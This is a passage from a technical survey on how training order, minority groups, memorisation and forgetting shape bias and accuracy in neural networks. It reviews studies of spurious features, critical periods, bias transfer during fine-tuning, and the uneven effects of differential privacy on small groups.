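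The first two rows differ mainly in the kind of classifier that training moves towards. In the model of Jain and colleagues, the core feature has no noise, so the best linear classifier relies on it. Yang and colleagues allow the core feature to be noisier than the spurious one. Because the background is misleading only in the very few minority examples, the best near-linear classifier then relies on the background, and more training of the same kind wouldn't change that.

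The last three rows have a core feature that is always right but hard to learn, so the main obstacle is training time. A minority with a fixed share keeps pushing the network towards the core feature, however weakly, and the network can eventually learn it. If the share shrinks as the problem grows, the push becomes too weak for the training time allowed. Neither theorem about persistence proves that the network would never learn the core feature with more training. A practical minority of 1% or 5% is a fixed share, but it may behave like a vanishing one if the developer stops training after a few hundred epochs.

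### The extra training a minority needs

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, study this delay without assuming any particular features. They split the training loss into majority and minority parts, and compare the model that training reaches on all the data with the one it would reach on the majority alone, which they call the stereotypical predictor. In the one-weight model of the second section, the first would have weight 0.8 and the stereotypical predictor weight 1.

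The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that the majority's loss has curvature of at least δ wherever its gradient is small, and that the minority's gradient and curvature never exceed a small number τ. Each stationary point of the loss on all the data then has exactly one corresponding "stereotypical" point within 4τ/δ of it, which is a stationary point of the majority's loss alone. The two points are closer together when the minority is smaller.

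The last stretch of training can still be slow when the stereotypical predictor is close to the final one. At the stereotypical predictor, the majority's gradient is zero, so only the minority's gradient moves the weights, and its size is at most τ. Each step moves the weights by at most ητ, and the steps get shorter as the model approaches the final predictor. If the two predictors are a distance D apart, getting from one to the other takes at least D/(ητ) steps. Bachoc and colleagues prove a lower bound on this extra training and measure it in experiments.

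In one experiment, researchers trained an 18-layer image network on two classes from CIFAR-10, with a minority of about 3%. They trained it first on the majority alone, which produced the stereotypical weights, and then on all the data. The final weights differed from the stereotypical ones by only 0.6% of their total length, but covering that distance took an average of 469 epochs over 30 runs. The researchers call the relative amount of this extra training the catch-up overcost. The minority's disadvantage also persisted with the AdamW optimiser and with XGBoost, a decision-tree method.

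### Stopping time and bias

When a developer stops training therefore also affects which bias the classifier has. In the main example of Jain and colleagues, stopping early would give a classifier that is right on 90% of examples and wrong on nearly all the rest. Stopping the same run much later would give one that uses the core feature. Between two crossings, stopping slightly earlier or later could change which population does better. Average accuracy can hide such changes, so a developer needs to track each group's accuracy throughout training.

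A crossing might also make small differences between runs visible. The theories describe a path that all runs share, but real runs move along it at slightly different speeds. If training stops near a crossing, two shuffles of the same data could leave different groups ahead. None of these studies tested this.

When training stops also matters for methods that use an early model to find minority examples. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains a model briefly, treats its errors as likely minority examples and gives them more weight in a second run. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the first model must train long enough to learn the spurious feature, or its errors will have little to do with the minority. Jain and colleagues warn that biases that come and go could mislead such methods.

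Longer training does not reliably stop a network from relying on spurious features. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained until it fitted every image still did badly on its worst group. Most of the models that recover learn from new examples at every step. The Waterbirds network saw the same 56 waterbirds on land in every epoch, so it could memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

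Real networks differ from these models in other ways too. The proofs about particular features cover only linear classifiers or networks with a single hidden layer, and they assume a constant learning rate and cleanly separated features. A photograph may contain several spurious features of different strengths, mixed up with the core one. A pretrained network already has useful features for both birds and backgrounds, so its training may involve choosing between features more than discovering them. The models are most useful for predicting which changes speed up or delay learning of the core feature, and much less useful for predicting the epoch at which a particular network will recover.

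## Lasting effects of the data a network sees first

A network can come to rely on a spurious feature even when every batch contains much the same mix of examples. Researchers have also changed the early data on purpose, then returned to normal data and checked whether a difference remained. A lasting influence of the data seen first is called a primacy effect. In a recency effect, the data seen last has more influence. For example, when Ganesh and colleagues gave the same final batches to different networks trained on census data, the networks' fairness gaps converged. Experiments on primacy usually change the data for many epochs, which is a much larger intervention than random shuffling.

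### Temporary defects in the images

A kitten that cannot see through one eye during an early critical period may permanently lose vision in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether image networks trained on CIFAR-10 have a similar period. They blurred the images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained each network on the blurred images for a set number of epochs, then on the sharp images for 160 more, as many as a control network had in total. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than the control's, by up to three times.

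In a second test, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began much later.

The kind of defect also mattered. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing every image with random noise did some harm, but less than blurring. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about real images from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred images that real ones have no fine detail.

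To look for a cause, the researchers measured the Fisher information in the weights, which indicates how much the network's predictions would change if the weights changed slightly. It rose sharply in the early epochs and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving slowly. Blur did the most damage around the time this information peaked. Most of the information was in the middle layers of a normal network, but in the top layers of a network trained on blurred images. It moved back towards the middle only if the blur ended early. These correlations don't prove that the concentration of information caused the lasting damage.

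The learning rate may be part of the explanation. In the main experiments it fell by 3% every epoch, so a network that switched to sharp images at epoch 100 continued at about 5% of the starting rate. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant rate of 0.001, but that is only a fiftieth of the starting rate in the main experiments.

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the main experiment with an 18-layer network and found the same pattern of damage. But when Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value after the blur ended, the network almost caught up with the control. Higher rates after the blur ended gave better results. Dropping the rate to 0.001 at epoch 20 or 40, when it would otherwise have been about 0.05 or 0.03, made the damage worse.

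Starting with too little data can do similar harm. Pawlak trained a network on only 1,000 of the 50,000 images before moving to the full set, and this lowered accuracy more than blur did. Resetting the learning rate removed the loss entirely.

In the experiment that comes closest to testing group bias, Pawlak corrupted the images of only some of the ten classes early in training. Afterwards, the network often assigned images from the other classes to the affected ones, but it did not start confusing the unaffected classes with one another. Overall accuracy could still remain high. Resetting the learning rate also helped less than when the defect affected every class. Pawlak plots these errors without listing accuracies, and a whole class is not the same as a minority group within a class. Still, the experiment is evidence that an early defect can cause lasting errors that don't show up in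 average accuracy.

### Competition in deep linear networks

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in a much simpler model. A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, so its output is a linear function of its input. In one version, the input goes through two separate pathways, A and B, and the network adds their outputs. For each feature, the pathways' contributions k_A and k_B must add up to a target strength s. If all the layers of a pathway start out equally strong, the equations for D layers reduce to

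growth rate of k_A ∝ D · k_A^(2 − 2/D) · (s − k_A − k_B)

The equation for k_B is the same with the letters swapped. The last factor is the remaining error, which both pathways share. With two or more layers, the pathway that already contributes more grows faster, and it may remove most of the error before the other has learned much.

For example, suppose s is 1, both contributions start at 0.01, and a researcher freezes B until A reaches 0.1. Without the freeze, each pathway would end at 0.5. With it, the results depend on depth:

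| Layers in each pathway | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.984 | 0.016 |

Freezing a pathway after the error has reached zero changes nothing. Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks with four layers in each pathway. When they froze pathway B for the first 150 epochs, pathway A learned every feature. Freezing that began at epoch 400 affected only the weaker features, which neither pathway had learned yet, and freezing that began at epoch 750 had almost no effect.

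In all these cases, the whole network learned the same function, so the freeze changed which pathway learned a feature but did not reduce accuracy. To study accuracy, the researchers trained networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table from 2,000 known ones. The networks first trained on a table built from ten underlying patterns, then on one built from five. Long training on the first table made networks with several layers worse at predicting the missing entries of the second, and the effect was larger in deeper networks.

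The damage disappeared when the researchers supplied 3,000 or 4,000 known entries. With fewer entries, many different tables fit the data, and the weights left by the first task influence which one the network finds. A minority group also has few examples, so early training might affect how a network classifies that group unusually strongly. This is only an inference, because Kleinman and colleagues did not study groups.

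### Primacy sensitivity and network size

The amount of harm may also depend on the size of the network. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, compare two copies of a network that differ only in their first phase of training. One copy begins with data from the target task and the other with different data, which the researchers call out-of-distribution. Both then go through the same second phase, which consists mostly of target data. For a network with N weights, the primacy sensitivity is

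Δ(N) = limit, as t → ∞, of [target loss at step t, other data first − target loss at step t, target data first]

A positive value means that the early data permanently harmed performance on the target task. Because training cannot continue indefinitely, the researchers train until performance on the target task levels off.

The first experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers and three sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. The out-of-distribution data were real images with fixed random labels, which a network can only memorise. The first phase had 30,000 updates and the second 120,000. Every fourth update in the second phase used another set of randomly labelled images, so the network still had to memorise a little. The random labels had their own output layer, so any interference had to come from the hidden layers.

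Narrow networks that began with random labels had substantially higher final error than equally narrow ones that began with the target task. The gap shrank sharply with width and almost disappeared for the widest networks. The narrow networks were large enough to learn the target task, since they did so when it came first. Those that began with random labels had forgotten most of them by the end, so the early data continued to do harm even after most of it was forgotten.

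To look for a mechanism, Harwani and Zheng compared the hidden units most active on the random-label data after the first phase with those most active on the target data after the second. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set has ten units and they share four, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. Overlap generally fell as networks became wider, as did primacy sensitivity. Wide networks may therefore have spare units for the new task, while narrow ones must reuse units that the early data shaped. But overlap rose again in some of the larger networks when the researchers counted only the most active of these units. They also did not change the overlap directly, so the evidence for this mechanism is correlational.

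The language-model experiments used transformers with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. In the first half of training, each model trained on either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model received three English updates for each update on the alternative. At all three sizes, models that began with an alternative had a higher final loss on English than models that began with English. The gap in the largest model does not contradict the results for images, because the amount of training data also grew with model size.

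However, the English-first models also saw far more English. At a billion weights, they had 75,250 English updates, compared with 32,250 for the others. The comparison is fair only if English performance had stopped improving, and Harwani and Zheng report that training was "largely sufficient for convergence". But a model of this size processed only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per weight, so more English might well have helped. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the amount of English rather than when it came in training. Achille and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every network the same number of epochs on sharp images.

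### Mixing in later data from the start

Harwani and Zheng propose a remedy called Exposure Therapy. At each step, with a fixed probability, the training program replaces the scheduled batch with one from a small sample of the later data. That sample also stays in the later data. In the language-model runs, the probability was 30% and the sample was a tenth of the English text. This lowered the final loss on English for all four alternatives and two different collections of English text. It also lowered the average loss over English and the alternative, so the improvement on English outweighed any worsening on the earlier subject.

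In separate tests on three text classification tasks, smaller networks needed more exposure. The smallest needed a rate of 20% to 30% to recover 90% of the accuracy of a network trained on the target task first. The remedy also generally helped language models that began with English and moved on to another subject, a setup closer to common practice. When the second half contained no English, the remedy made little difference to the final loss on code and mathematics but still helped with German and Finnish.

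These results don't show that early exposure is better than the same amount later. The program applies the remedy throughout training, which raises the number of English updates in the largest model from 32,250 to about 48,400. A fairer test would add the same number of English updates only at the end.

The experiments also measure loss or error on a whole target task, not accuracy for each group. A developer could treat a minority group as the target and introduce its examples early, much as Progressive Data Expansion does in its balanced warm-up, but Harwani and Zheng did not test this.

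### Bias that survives fine-tuning

More direct evidence on bias comes from transfer learning, in which developers pretrain a network on one dataset and fine-tune it on another. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) begin with a linear model. Fine-tuning never changes the part of this model's weights that is at right angles to all the fine-tuning inputs, so if the pretrained bias lies entirely in that part, further training on those inputs will not remove it.

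One of their experiments with deep networks resembles this case. They pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared only with dogs, then fine-tuned it on photographs without people. The final network's predictions still depended heavily on whether people were in the picture.

They also tested whether balanced data removes a gender bias. Using CelebA, they pretrained one network to recognise young and old faces on a biased dataset and another on a balanced one, then fine-tuned both on new, balanced data:

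| Group | Biased pretraining | Balanced pretraining | Balanced fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Young women | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Old men | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Old women | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

After fine-tuning, the first network was still more likely to call men old and women young, and it was more sensitive to gender than the second. This happened whether the researchers retrained only the last layer or every layer. They measured this primacy effect on a demographic bias but plotted its size without listing the numbers.

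Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some photographs of dogs in a network's pretraining data, so that the network associated the square with dogs. They then fine-tuned it on data where the square appeared equally often in every class. Retraining only the last layer, with the earlier layers frozen, did not fully remove the association, but retraining the whole network did.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that gender bias was easier to remove. They pretrained one network to recognise gender and three control networks to recognise other attributes, then fine-tuned every layer of each on 1,024 CelebA images. They did this for 11 attributes and measured bias by comparing women's and men's false positive rates. The network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the controls for seven attributes. It was more biased for the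 other four, but the difference shrank with more fine-tuning data. In separate runs, the difference disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

A small change in the fine-tuning data could also reduce bias. In one test with a different pretrained network, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and their false positive rate was 0.46 below men's. Raising women's share to 30% in the fine-tuning data, but not in the test data, cut the difference to 0.27 without reducing performance. Raising it to 40% cut the difference to 0.05 but slightly reduced performance.

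Wang and Russakovsky think the two studies disagree because Salman and colleagues froze some layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because bias lasted in the age experiment even when every layer could change and the network was fine-tuned on 10,000 images. The pretraining tasks also differed, which may be part of the reason. Salman and colleagues trained their network to use gender as a shortcut for age and then fine-tuned it on age again, so the shortcut was still partly useful when fine-tuning began. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained theirs on gender itself and then gave it a new task. This second explanation is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two designs directly.

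### Swapping pronouns near the end of pretraining

Language models provide some evidence of the opposite effect. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a set of models trained on the same public data in the same order, so that other researchers could repeat any part of the training with a change. The team repeated the last 7% of training for four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using the same text but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also repeated the last 21% with this change.

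On WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, every altered model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than the original. The largest model now favoured pronouns that went against the stereotype. On a second test, CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell at every model size, though the scores fluctuated a lot during training. General language performance was only slightly worse.

A change to the last 7% of training can therefore outweigh a pattern in the first 93%. But the change was drastic, because it removed masculine pronouns instead of balancing them with feminine ones. Biderman and colleagues did not try the same swap at the start of training, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect depends on the swap coming last.

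Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a similar change early in the training of two OLMo 2 models. They retrained the model with 1 billion weights from step 5,500 to step 6,000, and the one with 7 billion from step 2,000 to step 2,150. In documents that mentioned a profession the model stereotyped, they swapped the pronouns to go against the stereotype. Both models then showed less bias on WinoBias, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female.

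The researchers measured bias immediately after the altered stretch, so the result is also evidence of recency. To test for primacy, they would need to continue training on the original text and measure the bias again later. They averaged three runs of each version to allow for differences caused by the hardware.

### When early data outweighs recent data

Recent data dominated in the one-weight model with a single valley, whereas an early difference became permanent in the model with two. The experiments suggest which conditions favour each effect in real networks:

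| Condition | Favours early data | Favours recent data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | Small for the task | Large for the task | Measured on whole tasks by Harwani and Zheng |
| Amount of later data | Few examples | Many examples | Measured for gender bias by Wang and Russakovsky |
| Learning rate after the change | Low | High | Measured for overall accuracy by Pawlak |
| Layers that can change | Only the last | All of them | Measured for a planted bias by Salman and colleagues |
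| What the network must relearn | Features | Which label goes with which features | Measured for overall accuracy by Achille and colleagues |

For group accuracy, the first, third and last rows are inferences. The fourth row may have exceptions. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining only the last layer on the whole CelebA training set overcame a spurious correlation. This can work if the earlier layers already contain a good core feature and only its weight in the last layer has to increase. Retraining the last layer cannot create a core feature that pretraining failed to produce.

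A longer later phase does not always remove the effects of the early data. Achille and colleagues found that 160 epochs on sharp images did not undo the damage from earlier training on blurred ones, and Harwani and Zheng still found a gap in narrow networks after a second phase four times as long as the first. The early features may remain if the extra training uses a low learning rate or too few new examples.

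The strong recency effect in the census networks fits this account, because they were trained on plenty of data with a constant learning rate and no frozen layers. If the final batches mainly shifted each group's cutoff, the networks also had no new features to learn. This explanation is an inference, since Ganesh and colleagues did not vary the early data in the same way.

The trace of training order that *Fresh in memory* reports in a language model's internal activity faded without disappearing. At first, a simple classifier could use it to tell the first of six training stages from the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 epochs on mixed data, accuracy had fallen to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Biderman and colleagues found that the passages their largest model had memorised word for word were spread evenly through its training data, with no primacy or recency effect. Neither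 result measures bias, but together they give reason not to assume that every effect of order fades, or lasts, in the same way.

None of these experiments moves a minority group's examples to the start or end of training while keeping total exposure to each group fixed. A direct test would do that, then give every network the same long final phase of shuffled data and compare their accuracy on each group. Repeating the test with narrow and wide networks, and with high and low learning rates, would show whether the conditions in the table also apply to groups.

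## Which rare examples a network memorises, and which it forgets again

To measure memorisation, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares networks trained with and without a particular example. The difference is the example's memorisation score:

score = P(right label when trained with the example) − P(right label when trained without it)

Each probability is over the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the shuffling. If 95% of networks trained with a photograph of a duck in a forest label it correctly, but only 15% of networks trained on the same data without it do, the photograph's score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. For a duck on a lake, the figures might be 99% and 98%, which gives a score of 0.01.

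The score measures how much the network depends on an example, not whether it learned anything useful from it. The score would be equally high whether the network had picked up a scratch on the photograph or learned what ducks in forests look like. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that many researchers use "memorisation" to mean learning or fitting. By Feldman's definition, a network can fit a typical example perfectly without memorising it.

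Feldman proves that the expected average memorisation score over a training set equals the gap between training and test accuracy, apart from a negligible correction. The same reasoning works within a group. In the Waterbirds network of You and colleagues, the gap was 12.6 percentage points for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land. This suggests average scores of about 0.13 and 0.003, if the training and test images in each group are alike. These are rough estimates from one network, but the difference between the groups is large.

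### The long-tail argument

Feldman argues that a classifier often has to memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible. He models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as ducks in forests or gulls seen from below, with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. He also assumes that a classifier cannot label a subpopulation reliably until it has trained on at least one member.

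In a dataset of n birds, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. If one of them makes up about 1/n of all birds, learning from its single example can reduce the error on new birds by about 1/n. If the example is an outlier that will almost never recur, learning it gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the classifier does best by memorising both kinds.

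In the simplest version of the model, this gives a lower bound on the expected error:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the classifier gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance that it appears exactly once. τ is therefore the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. Feldman calculates τ for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is 0.47/n. With ten classes, a classifier that guessed the labels of such examples would be wrong 90% of the time, so not memorising them would add about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9,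 or 7 percentage points, to the lowest possible error of about 15%.

The argument also applies to some wrong labels. A classifier should learn a mislabelled bird's label if the bird is the only one of its kind, because it has no better information. If the bird resembles many correctly labelled ones, the classifier can use those to detect the mistake.

Feldman's theory is weakest for minority groups where it assumes that learning one example also changes the predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman proves this for some linear classifiers and argues that it is likely for deep networks. But a network that recognises a waterbird on land by a scratch on the photograph doesn't get better at classifying other waterbirds on land. The theory also assumes that common subpopulations reveal little about rare ones. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular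 Long-Tail* describes a later proof that single examples must be memorised, but says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

### What removing memorised examples costs

Measuring memorisation scores directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which would take millions of runs for 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores with far fewer runs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so every example was present in some runs and absent from others. An example's estimated score was the share of networks that classified it correctly when trained with it, minus the share that did so when trained without it. They used the same networks for every example, so 2,000 were enough for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

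About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing the images that scored at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The difference of 0.8 points is modest, but if the memorised images were mostly useless, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

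If the long-tail argument is right, many memorised images should also each help with a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large.

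CIFAR-100 had 1,015 of these pairs, whose training images made up at most 2% of the dataset. Removing those images lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all the loss fell on the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72.1% to 45.4%. Some pairs were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which makes memorisation look more useful than it would be on new images. Most of those pairs had effects above 40 percentage points, but over 80% of all pairs had smaller effects.

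Feldman and Zhang also found that most of the memorisation happens in the layers before the last. They retrained only the last layer, using features from a network that had seen all the data. In CIFAR-100, 38 images then had memorisation scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network. The earlier layers had already placed memorised images close to others of their class. A developer who retrains only the last layer may therefore leave most of the memorisation in place.

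### Limiting memorisation can cost small groups most

If rare examples are useful mainly when a network memorises them, anything that limits memorisation should do most harm to groups with few examples or many rare subpopulations. Feldman calculates the cost of capping every score at 0.5 in a problem with ten classes:

| Group | Training examples | Subpopulations | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the cap |
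|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| Large but more varied | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1% |

The best-studied method that limits memorisation is differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data has little effect on the trained model. If a network trained without an example would label it correctly with probability p, adding the example to the training data can raise that probability to at most e^ε × p + δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. For the duck in the forest, p is 0.15, so with ε = 1 the probability can rise to at most 0.41 and the score cannot exceed 0.26.

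Developers usually make training differentially private by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length, summing the gradients in the batch and adding random noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested the effect on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Compared with ordinary training, private training with ε = 6.23 lowered accuracy on 8s from 97% to 77% and on 2s from 99% to 98%.

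Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining them. A batch of 256 held only two or three 8s, and their gradients were much longer than those of other digits, so clipping shortened them more. The noise was then large enough to obscure what remained. Larger batches narrowed the gap but weakened the privacy guarantee.

In another test, the researchers trained a network to recognise gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. Factors other than group size also mattered. In a dataset of plants and animals, reptiles were relatively rare, but the privately trained network still classified them well.

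These experiments show that private training can harm small groups, but they don't prove that lost memorisation is the cause. At ε = 6.23, e^ε is about 508, so the formal guarantee would allow almost any memorisation score for the duck. Feldman's cap of 0.5 corresponds to an ε of only about 1.8. Clipping and noise may limit memorisation far more than the guarantee requires, but they also slow ordinary learning. Since 500 examples are enough for a network to learn what 8s have in common, slower ordinary learning could also explain the harm to that group.

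Later tests have given mixed results. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with private training at ε = 5 on six datasets. Under private training, the accuracy gap between the two groups grew significantly on four of them. It did not grow when the task was to predict whether people have a job, but the groups' error rates moved further apart. The paper also tested an earlier claim that the harm disappears if developers tune settings such as the learning rate for private training. Tuning always raised overall accuracy. Of the four datasets where the accuracy gap had grown, tuning narrowed it on two and returned it to the ordinary level on only one, where the task was to predict re-arrest.

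*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses the effect mathematically. In its upper bound on a group's test loss, the part due to privacy noise is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data and to the strength of its features relative to the noise. The bound also predicts harm within a class, and in the paper's experiment the handwritten digits that a private network got wrong were more often badly written.

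Pretraining on public data may avoid much of the harm. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports that large pretrained networks fine-tuned privately, including on chest X-rays, showed differences between subgroups comparable to those in non-private networks of similar accuracy. The researchers warn that a subgroup may need a minimum size for this. The result is probably because such networks already have most of the features they need and can rely less on the rare private examples. Pretraining would help less with a group that the public data also lack. In Xu and Chen's experiments, a pretrained network reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after private fine-tuning, but only 43% when the private images were rotated by 45 degrees.

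Memorisation also puts people's privacy at risk, because it makes it easier to find out that their data was in the training set. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a form of private training that reduces differences in this risk between groups. The method slightly lowers accuracy and does not correct any existing unfairness in the predictions.

### Forgetting events

The memorisation score describes a network at the end of training, but a network can also learn an example and then forget it during training. Toneva and colleagues define a forgetting event as the misclassification of a training example that the network had previously classified correctly. If its answers in successive epochs are wrong, right, wrong, right, right and wrong, the example has had two forgetting events. According to Feldman and Zhang's summary of this work, examples that a network never forgets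 tend to contribute little to its accuracy, so developers can often leave them out.

Forgetting events and memorisation scores measure different things. A network may forget an atypical photograph several times and still label it correctly at the end, only because it trained on the photograph again in the last epoch. That photograph would have a high memorisation score. An ordinary photograph near the boundary between two classes could have just as many forgetting events but a low score, if networks label it correctly about half the time whether or not they trained on it. The unstable predictions for test examples from small groups in the census experiments look similar, but they are not forgetting events because the networks never trained on those examples.

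### How the trace of an example fades

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test of forgetting, based on whether an attacker can tell from the trained model that an example was in its training data. The attacker mainly checks whether the model's loss on the example is lower than it would be if the model had not been trained on it. An example counts as forgotten after k further steps if the attacker's success has fallen below a chosen level.

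In one experiment, researchers trained an image network on ImageNet, inserted a batch of extra images ten times at epoch 50, and then continued with the normal data. When an attacker judged that an image had been in the training data, the judgement was almost always right at first. Ten epochs later it was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A second experiment added invented sentences to the training data of a speech recognition system, each repeated 20 times, and removed them after 50,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, the sentences became about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, they were only slightly easier to guess than sentences the system had never heard. A language model trained in a single pass also forgot inserted text within 10,000 steps.

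How long the network remembered an example depended most on how often it was repeated and how hard it was to learn. On ImageNet, an attacker's success at detecting examples repeated ten times took about 20,000 steps to drop below 70%. For examples that appeared once, it was already below 70% after 200 steps. The network also took longer to forget images that were hard to classify. Examples inserted just before the learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value remained detectable for much longer, because the later steps were too small to overwrite them quickly.

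The data seen last are therefore the most exposed. Once the researchers allowed for the number of steps since an example appeared, the stage of training at which it appeared had no consistent effect on forgetting. The language model forgot text inserted 10% of the way through training much as it forgot text inserted halfway through.

Jagielski and colleagues attribute the fading to random shuffling. In a test with a simple model and a fixed batch order, they gave the attacker the full training data and the exact order, so the attacker could repeat the training with and without an example and compare the results. This identified examples from epoch 5 with 97% accuracy, even after 95 more epochs. The early examples had changed the final weights, but someone who didn't know the order could not separate that change from the effects of everything else.

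Some effects can also be permanent. The researchers constructed a case for k-means, a method that sorts data into a fixed number of clusters, in which one unusual early example determines which clusters merge. Adding more data never reverses that outcome. This resembles the one-weight model with two valleys. The researchers found no such permanent effect in their ordinary networks, though their attacks may have been too weak to detect one.

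For fairness, the label a network gives an example matters more than whether an attacker can tell that the network was trained on it. The network's ability to label the example correctly and the attacker's ability to detect it fade at different speeds. For images repeated ten times, accuracy had levelled off after 20,000 steps, while the attacker was still right about 70% of the time. So a network can lose the benefit of having learned a rare example while the privacy risk remains.

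### Mislabelled and atypical examples

Mislabelled and atypical examples can have equally high memorisation scores, but networks forget them at different rates when training continues on other data. Maini and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, trained networks on one part of a dataset and then on the rest. The networks forgot mislabelled examples from the first part quickly and rare ones more slowly.

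A likely explanation is that the second part contains many correctly labelled examples similar to a mislabelled one, and each of them pushes the network towards the right answer. A truly rare example has few such neighbours. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that an example loses the most influence when similar examples follow it. The difference between mislabelled and rare examples also suggests a way to clean a dataset without discarding minority examples, which a filter based on loss or memorisation score alone might remove as errors.

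### Traces of order in a language model

*Fresh in memory* reports a different kind of trace of training order, found in a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained the model on six successive sets of questions about 16,000 famous people, whom they gave random made-up names so that the model could not use what it already knew. When they averaged the model's activity for each set, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training.

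Training the model again on an earlier set moved that set to the most recent end of the line, so the pattern reflected the latest training on each set, not the first. Extra training on a set also moved it towards that end. The researchers could train the model to name the stage at which it had learned about a person, with about 80% accuracy for people left out of this training.

The trace weakened but survived 30 epochs of mixed training. But when the researchers mixed all six sets from the start, a classifier used to detect the order did no better than chance. The lasting trace came from long blocks of separate data, which ordinary shuffling does not produce. The experiment measured whether the order could be read from the model, not whether the model was less accurate on questions about earlier people.

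### Whether position decides what a network keeps

None of these experiments moved minority examples to different positions in the training order and measured whether the network retained them. The closest evidence is that hard ImageNet images stayed detectable for longer than easy ones, and that networks forget rare examples slowly when training continues on other data. Both results suggest that a network might retain a minority example better than a typical one over the same delay, but neither study sorted its examples by demographic group or spurious feature.

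In batch learning, the delays are also short, because the network last trained on each example less than an epoch before training ended. The delay is at most about 5,000 steps on ImageNet, 1,070 in the census runs and 38 on Waterbirds with batches of 128. On ImageNet, showing images once per epoch for ten epochs left about as strong a trace as showing them ten times in a row, so after dozens of epochs, an example's place in the last one should matter much less. Position should matter most when the network trains on each example only once or twice, or when a developer fine-tunes it on data that leave out the minority.

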